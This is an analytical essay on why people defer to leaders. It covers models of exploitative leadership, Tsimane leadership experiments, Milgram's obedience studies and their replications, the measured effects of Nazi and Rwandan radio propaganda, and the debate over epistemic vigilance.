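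At 60%, the leader takes more than he provides. His supervision makes each follower 1 better off, but he then takes 1.2, leaving each 0.2 worse off. They would do better to break up the group, but they may not be able to. A follower who would lose 0.3 a round by leaving will stay and lose 0.2. Hooper and colleagues show that a leader can demand extra, up to almost the amount followers would lose in the process of replacing him. His power to punish makes this easier. To collect 1.2 from unwilling followers, he needs a punishment that makes them more than 1.2 worse off, and in the researchers' examples the leader's punishments are 1.5.

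The model predicts that people will accept leaders for work that needs many people, and whaling fits this well. In Lamalera, in Indonesia, a manager organises crews of eight to twelve men to hunt sperm whales, but small-scale fishing in the same community has no such role. The Inuit of northern Alaska hunted bowhead whales in crews under a formal chief. Leadership was much weaker among the nearby Mackenzie Inuit, who drove smaller beluga whales into shallow water from one-man kayaks. Each man kept whatever he harpooned, which also left less opportunity to free-ride.

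War also requires many people, each of whom is tempted to hang back. In a standard sample of the world's cultures, 74% of foraging societies had informal war leaders and another 7% had formal ones. Among societies that grew crops in gardens or shifting plots, 35% had informal war leaders and 55% had formal ones. But leadership that appears alongside conflict doesn't always serve the group. Hooper and colleagues warn that dominant people may just be asserting themselves over the rest as competition gets fiercer.

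### Elected leaders among the Tsimane

The Tsimane are a good group for testing whether leaders earn what they take, because they have little formal hierarchy and no recorded wars between villages. *Leadership in an Egalitarian Society* (von Rueden, Gurven and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which ten groups of seven men from two villages each did two unfamiliar tasks. They had to get everyone through a web of ropes without touching it, and cross a field on planks and bricks without stepping on the ground. Each group elected a leader for one task and did the other without one. A group earned 20 bolivianos (about $3) for finishing a task, or 40 if it finished within ten minutes. An elected leader could divide the money however he liked.

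| Village | Groups | Average time without an elected leader | Average time with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ton'tumsi | 6 | 15.3 minutes | 11.2 minutes |
| Virje | 4 | 34.0 minutes | 37.8 minutes |
| Both | 10 | 22.8 minutes | 21.8 minutes |

Leaders seem to have helped in Ton'tumsi, although with only six groups the difference could be due to chance. They made no clear difference in Virje, where households live further apart and family groups had been threatening to split the village. Von Rueden and colleagues suspect that a leader helps only people who are already used to working together. That idea fits poorly with Hooper's model, in which a leader is most useful to people who won't cooperate without one.

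The leaders did not enrich themselves. Neither 20 nor 40 coins can be divided equally among seven men, and in all 20 divisions, six men took the same amount and the seventh took less. Elected leaders divided the money ten times and gave themselves the smallest share in five of them. If they had chosen at random who got the smallest share, we would expect them to have taken it once or twice.

Von Rueden and colleagues also examined 40 real fishing trips, on which several households dammed a stream and stunned the fish with plant poison. The organisers' households took home 6.3 kg of fish per person and the others 5.2 kg, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most organisers also weren't repaid by someone else taking a turn at organising, since only nine of the 34 pairs of households that fished together more than once ever swapped the role.

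The leaders may have benefited in other ways. Von Rueden and colleagues compared the elected heads of 34 villages with other men, although they had data on wealth and meat for only some of them. The heads owned goods worth an average of $1,225, compared with $870 for other men, and received about twice as much meat from other households. The researchers think villagers had chosen men who were already successful in trade, but they measured wealth after the elections, so they can't rule out that holding office made the heads richer. A man who takes the smallest share in front of his neighbours may also expect to benefit later from a good reputation. Still, the leaders in the experiment did pass up an easy chance to take more.

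Studies that compare many societies cover more ground but in less detail. Garfield, Syme and Hagen (2020), in *Universal and variable leadership dimensions across human societies*, coded 109 features of leadership in 1,212 passages about 59 mostly non-industrial populations. They found that leaders were generally intelligent and knowledgeable, settled conflicts and received material and social benefits. Hunter-gatherers tended not to have leaders who could coerce them. Shamans didn't fit neatly into either the prestige or the dominance account, because people believed they could use supernatural powers both to help and to harm. Followers also find it harder to judge a shaman's skill than a hunter's, because it is harder to tell whether a ritual cured anyone than to count kills.

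These accounts support the link between prestige and skill better than they support the idea that followers want to learn. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, an earlier analysis of more than 1,000 such texts connected prestige with knowledge and skill, but found little sign that people preferred to copy prestigious people. They suggest that earlier anthropologists may not have been interested in who copied whom.

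### Resistance to leaders who overreach

Followers in small societies often have ways to restrain a leader. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm collected reports of how foragers and other egalitarian peoples treat a man who starts giving orders or taking more than his share. They greet him coolly, mock him and ignore his commands. If he persists, they may shun him, move camp without him, drive him out or kill him. The Tsimane are milder, but von Rueden and colleagues report that they criticise anyone whose anger threatens open debate. The people of Virje had removed their previous head after a few months.

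In terms of Hooper's model, these sanctions make a leader easier to replace and so limit how much he can take. Boehm's evidence shows that people in many societies use them, but not how many bullies went unpunished, because a group that is too frightened to resist leaves no story of resistance. Killing a leader is also a poor everyday check, since it is dangerous and far too severe a punishment for a small abuse.

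People can resist a leader more easily when there is little for him to control. Ronay points out that the Hadza move with the seasons and share their food, so no one can pile up possessions and make the others depend on him. The Yanomamö of Brazil and Venezuela, by contrast, get much of their animal protein from game that gathers at particular river bends. A strong man with allies can control one of these bends, which makes dominance more rewarding.

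### When followers want a dominant leader

People sometimes choose a leader who looks able to hurt them. Ronay reviews research showing that people support dominant leaders more during conflict between groups and in times of economic uncertainty. Experimenters have produced the same preference by prompting people to think about terrorist attacks or civil conflict. In an experiment by Griskevicius and colleagues, a frightening story also made people agree more with a group, so danger may make people more willing to follow in general.

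A strong leader may be worth having if he uses his strength to help his followers, by facing down enemies or making free-riders do their part. The Tsimane evidence partly supports this. The elected heads were stronger than other men. In the experiment, groups whose leaders were thought more likely to win a fight finished faster, and these leaders didn't take a larger share. But groups also did better when they considered their leader trustworthy and when the leader had more relatives in the group, and ten groups are too few to tell which of these qualities mattered. Von Rueden and colleagues also expected villages near the market town, which deal more with outsiders, to elect stronger heads, but found no sign of this.

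The preference is riskier among strangers. The Tsimane had known one another for much of their lives, so they could judge whether a strong man was also fair. Von Rueden and colleagues suggest that people who don't know each other are more likely to mistake an outgoing person for a generous one and put a narcissist in charge. Van Vugt and his colleagues treat such errors as an evolutionary mismatch, because people evolved to choose leaders they knew. In a large company, or in Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, people have to judge a stranger by his manner and title.

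### What deference shows about the follower

Suppose 95% of sound people and all of those who would obey anyone follow the leader who takes 6.8%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.05, so following him is almost no evidence that a person would obey anyone. Now suppose the leader takes 60% and anyone can leave without losing anything. Suppose also that 80% of those who would obey anyone stay, and 10% of sound people stay, perhaps because they haven't noticed what he takes. The ratio is then 8. If one person in ten would obey anyone before any people leave, someone who stays has a 47% chance of being one of them.

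These percentages are invented, but they show why freedom to leave matters so much. If leaving makes a follower worse off by 0.3 a round, nearly every sound follower stays too and the ratio falls back to about 1. The followers then lose out every day, even though their judgment may be sound. The problem is the arrangement that keeps them there, and fixing it would mean making it easier to leave or limiting what the leader can take.

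We can learn more about the follower from whether the leader's skill is relevant to the question. A young man who asks the best hunter about tracking has good reason to trust the answer. If he asks the same hunter how to treat a fever while an experienced healer is nearby, he is ignoring a better source, which Brand and colleagues' participants rarely did. If there is no healer, asking the hunter may still be better than asking someone at random.

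Deferring to a leader is also safer when people can check his power. A crew that can replace its captain after a bad season doesn't need to judge him perfectly at the start. But an observer has to see whether people can safely use the check, because an election does little good if the leader can punish anyone who votes against him.

People may also have good reasons to accept a bad leader. At the time of the experiment, the men of Virje had little confidence in their village head's ability to settle disputes. Several residents told the researchers that the rival families had all accepted him because he would not accomplish much. The village was close to splitting up, and each family may have preferred a weak head to a strong one from another family.

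## Milgram's experiments on obedience

In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, a man instructed volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks. In the best-known versions, most volunteers followed his instructions to the end, although they apparently believed the shocks were real and painful. Unlike the Tsimane, who elect leaders they have known for years, the volunteers had met this man only minutes before he began giving instructions, and he had no way of punishing them.

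### Thirty switches

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment on 40 men aged 20 to 50, among them postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers. Milgram paid them $4.50 each to take part in what he called a study of memory. Each man met an "experimenter" in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered accountant posing as another volunteer. A rigged draw always made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist, and said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent damage.

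The teacher tested the learner on word pairs and gave him a shock for each mistake, 15 volts stronger every time. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 volts ("Slight Shock") to 450, two steps beyond "Danger: Severe Shock". The machine was fake, although the teacher had felt a real 45-volt sample. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again at 315 volts and was silent after that.

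If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods, in order. The first was "Please continue". The second told the teacher that the experiment required him to go on, and the third that going on was essential. The fourth was "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men stopped there, nine stopped between 315 and 375 volts, and 26 of the 40 (65%) went on to 450. Fourteen Yale psychology students had predicted, on average, that about one person in a hundred would go that far. Few of the men seemed indifferent. They sweated, trembled and groaned, and 14 of them laughed nervously. Many who obeyed called the experiment senseless while they carried on.

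### From 1 in 40 to 37 in 40

The 65% figure comes from one of 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts and found that 43.6% of people (323 of 740) had obeyed. The table shows some of the versions.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
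| The learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The experimenter leaves after giving instructions | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
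| The teacher chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The pooled rate is an average over the versions Milgram happened to run, so it is a poor measure of how obedient people are in general. It would be lower if he had run more versions in which fellow teachers rebelled. The differences between versions show that most people gave the maximum shock only under particular conditions. Nick Haslam and his colleagues found that the most important condition was whether anyone told the teacher to raise the shock.

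They left out one version because going to 450 volts in it meant disobeying the experimenter, who told the teacher to stop while the learner urged him to continue. All 20 teachers stopped. So the teachers weren't looking for an excuse to hurt someone, but they gave the learner's wishes much less weight than the experimenter's.

### Replications up to 150 volts

Researchers can no longer put volunteers under as much stress as Milgram did. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) therefore stopped 70 adults at 150 volts, where they first heard the learner protest. In Milgram's experiment, 79% of the participants who went past that point continued to the end. Burger's participants obeyed only slightly less often than Milgram's. FORRT's open textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority* reports that seeing one other person refuse made no difference to Burger's participants. When Milgram's participants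 saw two people refuse, nearly all of them stopped.

In *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017), a partial replication in Poland, 90% of participants pressed the tenth switch, the highest allowed. In a later study by the same laboratory, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), half of the 80 participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner the material before testing him. Of these 40, 31 went to 150 volts, compared with 36 of the 40 who only tested him. The difference could easily be due to chance, but those who had taught him needed more prodding. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes another experiment, in which people obeyed a woman as readily as a man.

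In the 2025 teaching experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski removed the learner's final cry to be let out, so their participants never had to ignore it. We therefore can't multiply their 90% by Burger's 79% to estimate how many would have gone to 450 volts. None of these replications shows what people today would do when the learner falls silent.

### Four explanations

In his 1974 book, Milgram argued that people who accept an authority can enter an "agentic state", where they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and don't feel fully responsible for what they do. If so, obedient participants should have blamed the experimenter. But when researchers later asked them to divide up the responsibility, they gave him only slightly more than they gave themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's theory, reply that people may have felt less responsible during the session than they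 did after time to reflect. Experiments with real shocks offer some support for this. Caspar reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that people who gave shocks under orders felt less responsible than people who chose freely.

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue instead that people follow authorities they identify with, who present vicious acts as virtuous. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam who pooled Milgram's results.) On this view, Milgram's participants kept giving shocks because they thought they were helping science, so they should obey less when the study has no scientific purpose or when they identify more with the learner.

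A third possibility is that people obeyed because they couldn't face a confrontation. Milgram noted that people feared seeming arrogant and rude if they broke off. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which, on average, 55% of people obeyed in versions where stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, and 11% in versions where it did not. This is normative influence, as in Asch's experiments, but it comes from one experimenter instead of a group.

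Finally, some participants may have realized the shocks were fake. Gina Perry, who helped pool Milgram's results, found with other colleagues that people who believed the shocks were real obeyed less than those who doubted it.

| Explanation | What an outright order should do | What removing the scientific purpose should do |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic state | Work at least as well as a request | Little, if someone is still in charge |
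| Identification with science | Fail, because it gives no scientific reason | Reduce obedience |
| Fear of confrontation | Perhaps fail, because the experimenter has now been rude himself | Little |
| Disbelief | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

### The fourth prod

Of the four prods, only the last is plainly an order. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, the first three usually worked and the fourth always led to refusal. Haslam and Reicher's supporters take this as strong evidence against the agentic state, since people who see themselves as instruments of an authority should obey its orders.

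The comparison is not entirely fair, because only people who have already resisted three prods hear the fourth. Suppose half of those who hesitate yield to any prod 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. The first prod will work on 50% of the people who hear it. By the fourth, almost everyone left belongs to the stubborn half, so it will work on only about 10%, even though the wording makes no difference.

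Grzyb and Dolinski also reply that a polite request from someone in authority can effectively be an order, and that telling people they have no choice contradicts an earlier promise that they could leave. The second reply fits modern replications, which repeat the promise several times, better than it fits Milgram's 1963 experiment. Milgram's article mentions only that participants could keep their money whatever happened.

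Recordings of the sessions support the point about requests. David Kaposi listened to 140 of them and described them in The Open University's *‘Please continue’*. The experimenter used "Please continue" far more than the other prods, and it nearly always worked. One woman gave a shock of 405 volts, heard only silence, and asked whether the learner was all right. The experimenter said "Please continue", and she went on to 420. But people tended to leave when the experimenter tried to argue with them, and they left as soon as they thought he was being rude.

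The fourth prod therefore counts against the idea that people obey commands automatically. It doesn't show that participants were devoted to science, since people who feared making a scene would also find a polite request harder to refuse than an insulting one. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the study's scientific purpose. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, told some participants that the study was for marketing. This made no significant difference to obedience, which doesn't fit well with Haslam and Reicher's account. Online research by Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), *Engaged followership and toxic science*, gives that account mixed support. People completed more of an unpleasant task for neuroscience than for social science in two studies, but not in a third.

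If obedient participants were trying to help science, they should also have run the memory test carefully. Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* that Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked this on 136 recordings. None of the fully obedient participants followed the test procedure throughout. They broke its rules in 48.4% of the shock sequences, most often by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't have heard it. Participants who later refused to continue broke the rules in 30.6% of the sequences they completed.

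Those who refused may have broken fewer rules partly because they left early. Rule-breaking rose as the learner's protests grew louder and stayed high until the end, so they missed some of the period when it was most common. Panic could also make people careless even if they were keen to help the experimenter. Still, people who talk over the learner's answers are not conducting a memory test in any useful sense, and the experimenter rarely corrected them.

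### Did they believe it?

Milgram wrote that nearly all his participants were convinced that the shocks were real. He asked them to rate how painful the last shocks had been on a scale that went up to 14, and their average answer was 13.4. But participants who had just been through the experiment might have given the answer they thought Milgram wanted. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports a main finding that is nearly the opposite of Milgram's.

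The disagreement is partly about what participants believed. Someone can believe that the shocks hurt and also that Yale would never let a volunteer be seriously harmed, and the experimenter encouraged this trust in the volunteer's safety. Perry's finding also has more than one explanation, because people who obeyed to the end have a motive to say later that they never believed the shocks were real.

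If 10 of the 40 men in the 1963 experiment realized the shocks were fake and all 10 obeyed, then 16 of the other 30, or 53%, went to 450 volts believing the shocks were real. That much disbelief would make the result less dramatic but wouldn't account for it. Disbelief also doesn't explain why obedience fell so far when the experimenter left the room. People who thought the shocks were fake would have had no reason to spare the learner once nobody was watching.

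Caspar's experiments avoid the problem because the shocks are real and participants know it. Of about 800 people she tested, only 27 disobeyed. But the shocks are mild, so her results don't show how many people would knowingly risk a stranger's life.

### Trust in the man in charge

Milgram thought that obeying could look reasonable to his participants. Yale had an excellent reputation, the research had a worthy aim, and the learner seemed to have volunteered and lost a fair draw. Visitors to a laboratory can't check most of what a scientist tells them, and scientists seldom injure their volunteers, so trusting them is usually a good policy. *Authority Relationship From a Societal Perspective* quotes the view that obedience is vital to most human groups and therefore to our success as a species. On this view, Milgram exploited a disposition that normally serves people well. *Manufacturing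 Pessimism*, a 2026 critique, cites archival research suggesting that he kept adjusting the procedure to produce high rates of obedience.

The evidence supports only part of this reading. If trust in a respected institution was the main cause, obedience should drop sharply without one. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in industrial Bridgeport, 19 of 40 people obeyed, compared with 26 of 40 for the same script at Yale. That difference could be due to chance. Grzyb and colleagues also found no significant effect of holding the experiment outside a university. In another of Milgram's versions, the experimenter was called away and left a fellow volunteer, secretly a confederate, in charge of choosing the shocks, and 11 of 20 people obeyed. People seem to have deferred to whoever was running the session, with little regard for credentials. This disposition is cruder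 than trust in experts or respect for prestige. These experiments can't show whether people inherit this disposition or learn it at school and at work.

The argument that obedience is beneficial also leaves out harm to other people. The exploitation threshold from the discussion of docility compares only the follower's own gains and losses. A teacher who gave a 450-volt shock lost nothing if the learner suffered. A habit of obeying could therefore benefit the people who have it, and spread, even if it regularly harmed others.

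### Explanation and excuse

Obedience usually works out well, which explains why people are ready to obey. But this doesn't show that they didn't know what they were doing or couldn't help it, which are the usual excuses, or reasons to blame someone less.

Milgram's participants could partly plead ignorance, because the experimenter had assured them that the shocks would do no lasting damage. If injuring a man is 10,000 times as bad as abandoning a session, continuing is reasonable only while the risk of injury is below about 1 in 10,000. Suppose one study in 100,000 goes badly wrong. It is then reasonable to trust the experimenter at the start. But later the learner pounds on the wall and goes silent. If that is 1,000 times as likely when something has gone wrong, the risk rises to about 1%, or 100 times the limit. These figures are invented, but the participant could have looked into the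 next room before pressing another switch. Even if he didn't fear an injury, he could tell that he was hurting a man who had stopped cooperating.

McKay and Dennett's leniency towards people who believe a liar doesn't help much here either. A lie excuses someone who would have been acting well if it had been true. A nurse who gives a patient poison that a colleague has labelled as medicine has done nothing wrong as far as she knows. But the participants who believed Milgram's lie thought they were causing severe pain, so those who saw through it have the better excuse.

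The men who obeyed had a choice. Refusing would have meant only a few uncomfortable moments, and 14 of the 40 men did refuse. The stress is a reason to blame the others less, since it is harder to act well when one is frightened and has little time to think. But it does not excuse them entirely, and many of them knew at the time that they were acting against their own values.

How much blame people still deserve for obeying depends on why they obeyed. A person in an agentic state feels less responsible, but that doesn't mean he is. Someone who obeys because he fears a confrontation is being weak, while someone who identifies with the cause has made the act his own. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) cites historical research suggesting that Nazi officials such as Adolf Eichmann knew what they were doing, believed in it and showed initiative. If so, blind obedience is a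 false excuse for what they did.

A person whose judgment normally works well can still do something wrong, so whether someone is to blame is a separate question from whether they have a defect. If Milgram's 40 men count as sound, 65% of sound people go to 450 volts. A defective person is then at most about 1.5 times as likely to do so (1 divided by 0.65), and going that far barely distinguishes the two. Going to 450 volts when free to choose the level could be much stronger evidence of a defect, because only one person in 40 did it, and the ratio could therefore be as high as 40. These ratios can't rule out a weakness that nearly everyone shares. There probably is one, since people who had good reason to trust the experimenter at 15 volts kept deferring to him after those reasons had run out. It is best described as a mismatch between their deference and their reasons for it, which Milgram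 deliberately exploited.

The setting was easier to fix than the people in it. One man controlled the session, the shocks increased in small steps, and the teacher had nobody else to consult. When a second experimenter objected, only 4 of 20 people went on to 450 volts. A hospital or an army can apply this by giving a second person the authority to call a halt and making sure the people who carry out orders can hear that person.

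## Propaganda by radio and the dispute over how gullible people are

Most of Milgram's volunteers stopped obeying once the experimenter left the room. A radio announcer is never in the room, and his listeners can switch him off, but many governments have still expected radio to win people over. In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, claimed that his party could not have taken power without radio, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

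Such claims are hard to check, because people who tune in to propaganda may already agree with it. Economists have therefore looked for cases where something other than opinion determined who was exposed to it.

### German radio before and after January 1933

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses two sudden changes in what German stations broadcast. From 1926 to 1928 the stations avoided politics. In 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy at the time, began using them to defend itself. Then Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of them. Nazi officials had appeared on the radio four times in the previous ten years, but they appeared 28 times in the five weeks before the election of March 1933.

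The researchers calculated radio signal strength in each of more than 900 districts and compared it with changes in the Nazi vote. Because transmitters stood near big cities, the researchers adjusted for population, distance from a city, occupations and earlier votes. In 1928, when radio carried no politics, reception was not significantly linked to the Nazi vote. After that, the effect changed direction when the content of the broadcasts did, which is hard to explain if districts with good reception simply had different politics.

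| Election | Whom radio favoured | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The last column is an extrapolation, since every district had some listeners. Adena and colleagues also estimated that the broadcasts persuaded about 37% of their audience not to vote for an extremist party in 1930, and about 10% to vote for the Nazis in 1933. Both figures assume that four voters listened to each registered set. The Nazis had less time in 1933, and they aimed their campaign at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also easier to dissuade people from voting for a party than to persuade them to vote for one.

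By these estimates, radio accounted for 2.9 percentage points of the Nazis' 43.9 percent vote share in March 1933, or about one Nazi voter in fifteen. Most Nazi voters were therefore not swayed by radio.

For the later 1930s, the researchers compared cities by counting anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and Jews deported before 1942, when deportations still depended largely on denunciations by neighbours. A one-standard-deviation increase in radio signal strength, a typical difference between cities, raised deportations by 21% and letters by 22%.

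The effects were about three times as large as these averages in cities where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In cities that had a Jewish community at that time but no such attack, the same increase in signal lowered deportations by 28% and letters by 45%. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners there recognised the propaganda as false and thought worse of the regime. If the broadcasts had only told people that they could attack Jews without being punished, they should not have reduced deportations or letters anywhere. But this comparison is weaker than the one for elections, because it compares different cities at one time, and those cities may have differed in other ways.

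### What Nazi schooling left behind

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for the effects of Nazi teaching half a century later. Under the Nazis, children were taught racial ideology throughout the school curriculum and in the compulsory Hitler Youth, whose handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to the subject. The researchers used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to all three questions that were only about Jews, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

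About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with about 4% of the whole sample. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth put the difference between this group and everyone else at 5.8 percentage points. Committed anti-Semites were also unusually common among women born in the 1920s, but not among men born then. The researchers suspect that many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the Nazi party's own army, and died in the war.

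People don't choose when they are born, so prior opinion can't explain who was exposed to the schooling. But the same generation also lived through the war and Germany's defeat, and comparing birth years can't separate their effects from those of the schooling.

Local opinion affected how much the teaching achieved. Before the First World War, some German parties had campaigned on little except hostility to Jews. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that being born in the 1930s raised a person's chance of being a committed anti-Semite by about 4 percentage points in places where these parties had won no votes, and by about 8 points where they had won 10% of the vote. The number of radios, cinema seats and party members in a town made no further difference, so they attribute the effect to schools and youth organisations, which were much the same everywhere. They reach this conclusion by elimination.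 It needn't conflict with the findings on radio, because radio may add little for a child who hears the same message in class every day.

Even in the worst-affected group, only one person in ten gave extreme answers to all three questions. Some of the others may have held such views in 1945 and later dropped them, or learned not to admit them to an interviewer.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

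Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. A radio station called RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much difference the station made by comparing villages that could receive RTLM with similar villages nearby where hills blocked the signal.

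The study compared 1,065 villages with others in the same district, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter, and used later prosecutions to measure how many people had taken part in the violence. Villages with full reception had 62–69% more prosecutions than villages with none. Reception of the state station, Radio Rwanda, which was much less inflammatory, made no significant difference, so the effect probably came from RTLM's content.

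Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the station led about 51,000 people to take part, or 10% of the roughly 510,000 prosecuted nationwide. They include about 22,000 people prosecuted for militia violence, of whom an estimated 6,000 took part because their own village could receive RTLM and 16,000 because neighbouring villages could. Interviews with perpetrators suggest this was because the broadcasts influenced a small number of local leaders, who then recruited people face to face. The station also appears to have had more effect where fewer people could read and where Tutsis were a smaller minority.

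These figures don't measure how many people believed what they heard. RTLM also made clear that the government would not punish Hutus for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and would treat those who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy. The threat was credible because militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A man who believed none of the station's lies about Tutsis could still have joined in out of fear or greed.

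The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the station's importance in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He examined who could hear RTLM, when the violence happened and what the station broadcast, and he interviewed perpetrators. He rejected the common view that RTLM was a main cause of the genocide, but found that it had effects under certain conditions. His conclusion is compatible with an estimate that the station caused 10% of the violence.

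A later critic, writing in the journal *Civil Wars*, doubts even the 10%. He announced his article in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by FIRE, an American free-speech group. He objects that a map of reception shows where people could have listened, not whether they did. In 1991 only about a third of households owned a radio. If hills distributed reception at random, low listenership would reduce the measured effect and could not create one. But if hardly anyone in a village listened, it is harder to see how the station could have raised participation there by more than 60%. Either word of mouth spread the message widely, or the hills affected the killing in some other way, such as by making certain villages easier for militias to reach. Yanagizawa-Drott partly addressed this second possibility by adjusting for the distance to roads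 and towns.

### The case against easy influence

Simon argued that docile people save effort by not checking what they are told. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, reply in effect that everyone has to do some checking. If other people were always honest, it might be sensible to believe them blindly, since they are wrong about as often as we are and know things we don't. But speakers want to have some effect on their listeners, and a false statement may have that effect when a true one would not. If listeners believed everything, speakers would lie whenever it suited them, and people would evolve to stop listening, just as the animals in Smit's example stop retreating from empty threats. Because people do listen to one another all the time, Sperber and colleagues infer that they must have mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for judging what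 they hear and who is telling them.

On this view, people can be vigilant and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to walk into us, but we also pay some attention to where they are going, and more when someone looks drunk or angry.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who worked on that article, goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by politicians, preachers or advertisers. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he describes how people check claims. They compare a claim with what they already believe, and are sceptical if it seems too implausible. If it seems plausible, they judge it mainly by its source, such as a newspaper they consider reliable or a colleague who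 knows the subject. A good argument can also persuade them of something they first found implausible. In experiments, most people get trick questions in logic or mathematics wrong and feel sure they are right, but they change their minds quite easily once someone explains the mistake.

Mercier thinks many false stories spread because they justify something people already felt. In every country some people distrust vaccines, perhaps because injecting a healthy baby with something related to a disease seems like a bad idea. The reasons they give vary from place to place. Opponents of the smallpox vaccine once said it would turn people into cows, while more recent opponents of vaccines in the West say vaccines cause autism. If the stories caused the distrust, we would expect the distrust to vary as much as the stories do.

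Mercier thinks humans started out hard to influence and became more open, rather than starting out believing everything and becoming more sceptical as liars became more skilful. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to show them where something is, because they have little reason to trust one another. If our distant ancestors were more like chimpanzees than like us, they would have been hard to influence too. Vigilance allowed humans to become more open, since people who can reject bad information can safely listen to more of it. So a person whose vigilance fails should become harder to persuade.

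The German evidence supports Mercier's claim that people accept what fits their existing beliefs. Propaganda worked best where hostility to Jews was long-standing, and seems to have backfired in some cities where it was not. His claim that mass persuasion nearly always fails is harder to defend. A shift of three percentage points can decide an election, and Nazi schooling apparently had a lasting effect even in towns with no record of voting for anti-Semitic parties. He could reply that the children's vigilance was working normally, since their teachers and youth leaders agreed with one another and the regime had silenced almost anyone who might have contradicted them. That is a fair defence of the children, but it also shows that a government can defeat people's vigilance by controlling the sources they use to check what they are told.

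### Whether vigilance keeps speakers honest

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian has questioned the basic claims of the vigilance account. In *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, Sperber (2013) replied that speakers tell the truth in large part because hearers are vigilant. But speakers might be honest for other reasons. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge in their original article, for example, that the truth is usually easier to keep track of than a lie. If such reasons were enough to keep speakers honest, communication could survive among fairly credulous people.

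Sperber's answer can hold even if people are poor at spotting lies. Suppose a liar gains g if the listener believes him and loses L if she catches him. If she catches a share q of lies, lying benefits him only when (1 − q)g is greater than qL, which means q is below g/(g + L). If he loses nine times as much when caught as he gains when believed, she can deter him by catching just over one lie in ten. That could describe a village where everyone knows him and will remember. A swindler who leaves town may lose only a quarter of what he would have gained. People would have to catch more than four lies in five to deter him. Vigilance could therefore keep neighbours honest while giving little protection against strangers.

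*Book Review*, an anthropological review of Mercier's book from Traditions of Conflict, doubts that vigilance keeps even small communities honest. The reviewer agrees that people are not especially gullible, but thinks that deception is common and often works. The failure of mass propaganda is little evidence of how our ancestors dealt with one another, because they lived without mass media. In small societies, people often profit from secret or supposedly supernatural knowledge. Blacksmith clans among the Mande of West Africa, for instance, work hard to keep their neighbours believing in their occult powers. The review also cites the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who argues that shamans put on ever more elaborate performances because they compete to convince people that they can control things like illness.

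These performances make sense only if the audience is hard to convince, so they are also some evidence of vigilance. But vigilance helps the audience little when cures are so hard to verify. The review's examples are limited evidence of deception, because most of the blacksmiths believe in their own powers and so aren't simply lying. A list of cases also doesn't show how often deceivers fail.

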